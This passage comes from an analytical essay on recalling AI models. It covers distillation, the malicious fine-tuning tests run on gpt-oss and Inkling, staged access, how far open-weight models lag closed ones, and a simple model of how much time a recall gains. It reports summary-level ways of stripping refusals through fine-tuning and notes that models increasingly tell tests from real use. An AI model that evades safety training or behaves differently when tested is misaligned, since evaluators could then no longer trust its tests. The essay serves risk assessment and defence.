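A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer's case for releasing a model might include the step "if we discover a dangerous ability after launch, we will take the model down". Taking the model down would stop misuse through the developer's own service, but it wouldn't remove saved outputs or models that people have trained on them, so the developer needs a separate argument about copies. It could argue that a copy would gain too little of the dangerous ability to matter, that nobody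 could collect enough outputs before a recall, or that existing defences would be enough even if copies had the ability.

How much a recall helps depends on the kind of harm. Stopping the service ends most of the harm when the problem is mass exposure, as it was with GPT-4o's flattery. But if a model could help a small group make a biological weapon, one good copy might be enough for the group to do so even after a recall.

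Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, reviewed an existing set of risk-management procedures and found that many depended on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts those procedures for open-weight models. Developers who offer a model as a service should check their own procedures for the same dependence, because they can roll back the service but not the copies.

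### Testing what others could add

Developers of open-weight models used to report mainly how often the released version refused harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, so those figures are a poor guide to what a malicious user could do with the model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to train the model to be as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

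They assumed a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. Using reinforcement learning, they first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general ability. They then trained separate versions for biology and for computer security.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to find. The trained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. It exceeded the approximate expert score on long written questions but scored below experts at finding errors in procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to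 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser.

For computer security, they trained the model on 264 contest challenges in which the solver breaks into a practice system. Its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Without hints, every model they tested failed every exercise on a simulated network. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early, and more security training did little to fix these.

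Wallace and colleagues also tried distillation by fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions from an internal precursor of o3, but the model didn't improve. This is weak evidence about what a copier could gain today, because the models available to distill from in 2026 are much stronger.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used the tests to answer two questions. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

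OpenAI invited outside assessors to review this work instead of repeating it, because the training was so expensive, as OpenAI later explained. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations. It judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six most urgent and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI said it had internal thresholds but did not share them, so an outsider can't check how close the model came. (METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication.)

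The test's assumptions about the attacker are a bigger limitation. METR points out that the test left out anyone with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology company that did major retraining and then published the new weights. Tse and colleagues explain that once one capable team publishes a modified model, everyone else can download it, even if most users could never do the work themselves. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers state the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they test.

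Time is the hardest of these to allow for, because a test can only use the training methods and source models that exist when it is run, while anyone holding the weights can wait for better ones. A developer can repeat the test each year, but once the model is released, a bad result can only help it warn people and decide better about its next model.

### What later developers have done

Thinking Machines Lab applied a similar test to Inkling, an open-weight model it released in July 2026. The company's post *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes versions of Inkling that it trained to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models could. The fine-tuning study was apparently narrower than OpenAI's, since the post describes removing refusals but not training the model to be better at biology or hacking. Four outside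 organisations also tested Inkling before release.

Tse and colleagues recommend worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step before any release of frontier weights. They also want developers to set a lower danger threshold for an open-weight model than for a served one, because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor them all.

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted attempts to restore such knowledge, but OpenAI had less success. It roughly halved several sources of biological text in gpt-oss's training data, and the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of the filtering may explain the difference. Halving the relevant text is also a much weaker measure than removing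 it.

These tests all start from the weights. The developer of a served model needs to know what somebody could make from the model's outputs, so it should distill a copy itself. It could take the best available open-weight model, train it on as many outputs as a copier might plausibly collect, and then apply reinforcement learning. Tests of dangerous ability would show how much of the gap between the open-weight model and the served model the copy had closed. OpenAI's internal study of reasoning traces did much of this for programming and defensive cybersecurity, so a large developer could use this method.

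A good test result would not prove that a release is safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. A developer should therefore leave a margin between the worst result it finds and the worst result it could accept.

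### Who gets access first

People need access to a model before they can copy it, so the order in which a developer grants access determines who can copy the model and when. The developer can widen access later, but it can't take back published weights.

| Stage | Who can copy | What they can take | What a recall ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users | A few identified organisations | Outputs | All use of the source |
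| Public hosted service | Any customer, including one using a false name | Outputs, in much larger numbers | All use of the source |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Any customer admitted to it | Outputs of the source and of fine-tuned versions | All use of the source and of versions on the developer's machines |
| Open weights | Anyone | The weights and everything they can generate | Only the developer's own service |

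Vetting users leaves the developer with a short list of people who could have copied the model, all of whom have signed an agreement, though copying is still possible. The developer loses that advantage when it opens the model to the public. If MiniMax switched to copying a new Claude model as fast as Anthropic claims, a developer may have only a day of public access before serious copying begins.

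Thinking Machines proposes to move through stages like these as evidence accumulates. Defenders would get early access to find and fix weaknesses, and vetted researchers could study the weights. The public would then get a monitored service before any open release. Anthropic similarly gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to prepare their defences. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI also released GLM-5.3 in stages. Security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights last. Z.AI co-wrote that account, which doesn't include the partners' findings.

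Others propose making some of the stages permanent. Toh and Jain want regulators to sort models into three tiers and keep the weights of the top tier off public websites. CFG, a European think tank, suggests that some weights might in future be available only to verified users for approved purposes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also argues for tiers instead of a choice between open and closed.

Supporters of staged release acknowledge that, although defenders learn by using the model, each new group given access adds people who could misuse or copy it. Thinking Machines has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage. Without a rule for this, competition could push developers through the stages on a fixed schedule that ends in open release. Trusted users' behaviour is also a poor guide to what the public will do.

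Once a model's weights are public, people can copy it without opening an account or hiding their identity. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data generated by open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Anyone can now use Inkling to generate training data for another model.

### How far behind open models are

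Even if nobody copies a recalled model, other developers will eventually release weights that match it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated how long this takes for hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The paper compares the release dates of open and closed models that perform about equally well.

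On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag behind closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It places less weight on the network result, which comes from a smaller set of exercises.

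Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, using outside data. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports an AISI official's estimate of five to seven months.

These are averages of past performance. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps in hacking ability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

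### How much time a recall gains

A recall of a served model gains the time between the recall and the day when somebody outside the developer's control has a model just as good. That model could be an improved copy or another developer's open-weight model. Suppose that

- the source is public for D months before the recall;
- open models match it L months after its release;
- a copier finishes a distilled copy m months after the recall, with a gap recovered of g;
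- further training then closes a fraction r of the original gap each month.

Then

time until open models match the source = L − D

time until the copy matches the source = m + (1 − g) / r

and the recall gains whichever is shorter.

For example, a developer releases a model on 1 March and recalls it on 1 April, so D is 1. Let L be 5 months, within AISI's range, and let the copy take a month to train and recover 0.6 of the gap. Let further training close 20% of the original gap each month, which is the average rate at which open models would have to improve to catch up in five months. Then

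open models: 5 − 1 = 4 months

copy: 1 + (1 − 0.6) / 0.2 = 3 months

The copy matches the source model on 1 July, and open models match the source on 1 August. The recall therefore delays the copy's holder by three months and everyone else by four, unless the holder publishes the copy.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low value | Time gained | High value | Time gained |
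|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time public | 3 days | 3.0 months | 90 days | 2.0 months |
| Gap recovered by the copy | 0.3 | 4.0 months | 0.9 | 1.5 months |
| Share of gap closed each month | 10% | 4.0 months | 40% | 2.0 months |
| Time to train the copy | 2 weeks | 2.5 months | 3 months | 4.0 months |
| Open-model lag | 4 months | 3.0 months | 7 months | 3.0 months |

The gap recovered changes the answer most, by two and a half months. Developers are also less likely to know it than most of the other figures, because outsiders don't report what their private copies can do. The open-model lag makes no difference here because the copy catches up at least as soon as open models do. If nobody has a useful copy, the lag matters most. The recall then gains three months if the lag is four months, and six months if it is seven.

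How long a model is public matters more than it appears to from the table, because a longer release also lets a copier collect more. The recall gains 4.9 months if the model is public for three days and the copy recovers only 0.1 of the gap, but two months if the model is public for 90 days and the copy recovers 0.8 of it.

Claude Fable 5 was public for three days, and the known copies seem to have learned little from it. If its suspension had been permanent and open models had trailed it by the lag AISI reported, they would have matched its hacking ability between early October 2026 and early January 2027. But Fable 5 appeared after the April jumps that AISI was reluctant to extrapolate from, so open models could have taken longer.

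The calculation overstates the benefit of a recall in one way, because a model can be dangerous before it matches the source. If the danger begins once a model has closed 60% of the gap, the copy in the first example is dangerous as soon as it is trained, and the recall gains one month instead of three. The calculation may also understate the benefit, because recalling a leading source could slow open models down and lengthen L if they keep up partly by learning from closed ones, as the US agencies allege.

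For an open-weight model, the calculation is simple: a recall gains no time against anyone who has already downloaded the weights.

### Using the time

The developer still has the recalled model and can use it for defence. If the developer recalled the model because of its hacking ability, it can run the model on widely used software to find the weaknesses a copy would find, then report them privately to the software's maintainers. Three months is long enough to fix many individual flaws, but is much less likely to be enough for a hospital or power company to replace old equipment that nobody maintains.

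A fix also has to reach the machines that need it. Publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was, so organisations that install it late may be worse off than before. The developer should warn the most exposed organisations early and tell them what kinds of attack to expect. For biological risks, governments could use the time to require companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, one of the measures Tse and colleagues list.

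A recall can waste some of the time it gains by taking the model away from defenders too. The June 2026 order cut cyberdefenders off from Claude Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. A recall that exempted vetted defenders would gain nearly as much time and waste less of it.

Early access gives vetted defenders time with a model before its wider release, when few outsiders have any of its outputs to train on. A recall can also give defenders time, but by then someone may already be improving a copy.

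### Closed weights, open weights and adaptation

Some people conclude that developers should never publish the most capable weights. Developers lose control of weights after release, and Toh and Jain point out that safety tests of the original model don't carry over to modified versions. They cite a team that removed the safety training from a 70-billion-weight Llama model for under $200. Distilling a model offered only as a service, by contrast, takes effort and usually yields only part of its ability.

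Critics can object that if open models follow within 4 to 7 months, a developer that keeps its weights closed only delays the danger and leaves a few companies in control of the technology in the meantime. The delay is still valuable if defenders use it, and it would probably be longer if more developers kept their best weights closed. The argument for closed weights is therefore stronger as a common rule than as one company's policy.

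Supporters of openness can count the loss of recall as one of the benefits. Fable 5's customers lost their model overnight because of a government order, and nobody could have done that to people running open weights on their own machines. AISI lists privacy, low cost and a base that providers can't change or withdraw among the advantages of open models. One long run of AISI's network exercise cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Open weights also help safety research. Thinking Machines points out that studying the weights directly showed researchers how easily refusals can be removed.

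Supporters also argue that a release adds little risk if similar weights are already available. OpenAI and Thinking Machines relied on this argument when they released their models. The test is reasonable for one release but can fail over a series. If each new model scores three points higher than the best open model before it, every release looks like a small step, but ten releases add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and urged developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

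A third group puts adaptation first. Containment fails if a single capable copier succeeds, but a repaired flaw stays repaired regardless of who attacks it or with which model. Defences also work against copies nobody knows about and models not derived from the recalled one. Tse and colleagues build part of this argument into their risk thresholds, so a model could be too dangerous to release one year but acceptable later, once defences have improved.

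The main objection to relying on adaptation is that defences may not improve fast enough. Zhang notes that a defender has to guard every route because an attacker needs only one. Software makers can sometimes send out a fix in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. Adaptation therefore offers more protection against a model recalled for its hacking ability than against one recalled for its knowledge of pathogens.

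Few people hold only the third position, because adaptation takes time and containment is one way to gain that time. In practice, people disagree about whether containment or adaptation should come first. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights can strengthen defences, since defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own systems. Supporters of closed weights would give vetted defenders access and build the defences before anyone else gets the model. That order seems safer when a weakness takes months or years to fix, because publishing the weights can't be undone if the defences are late.
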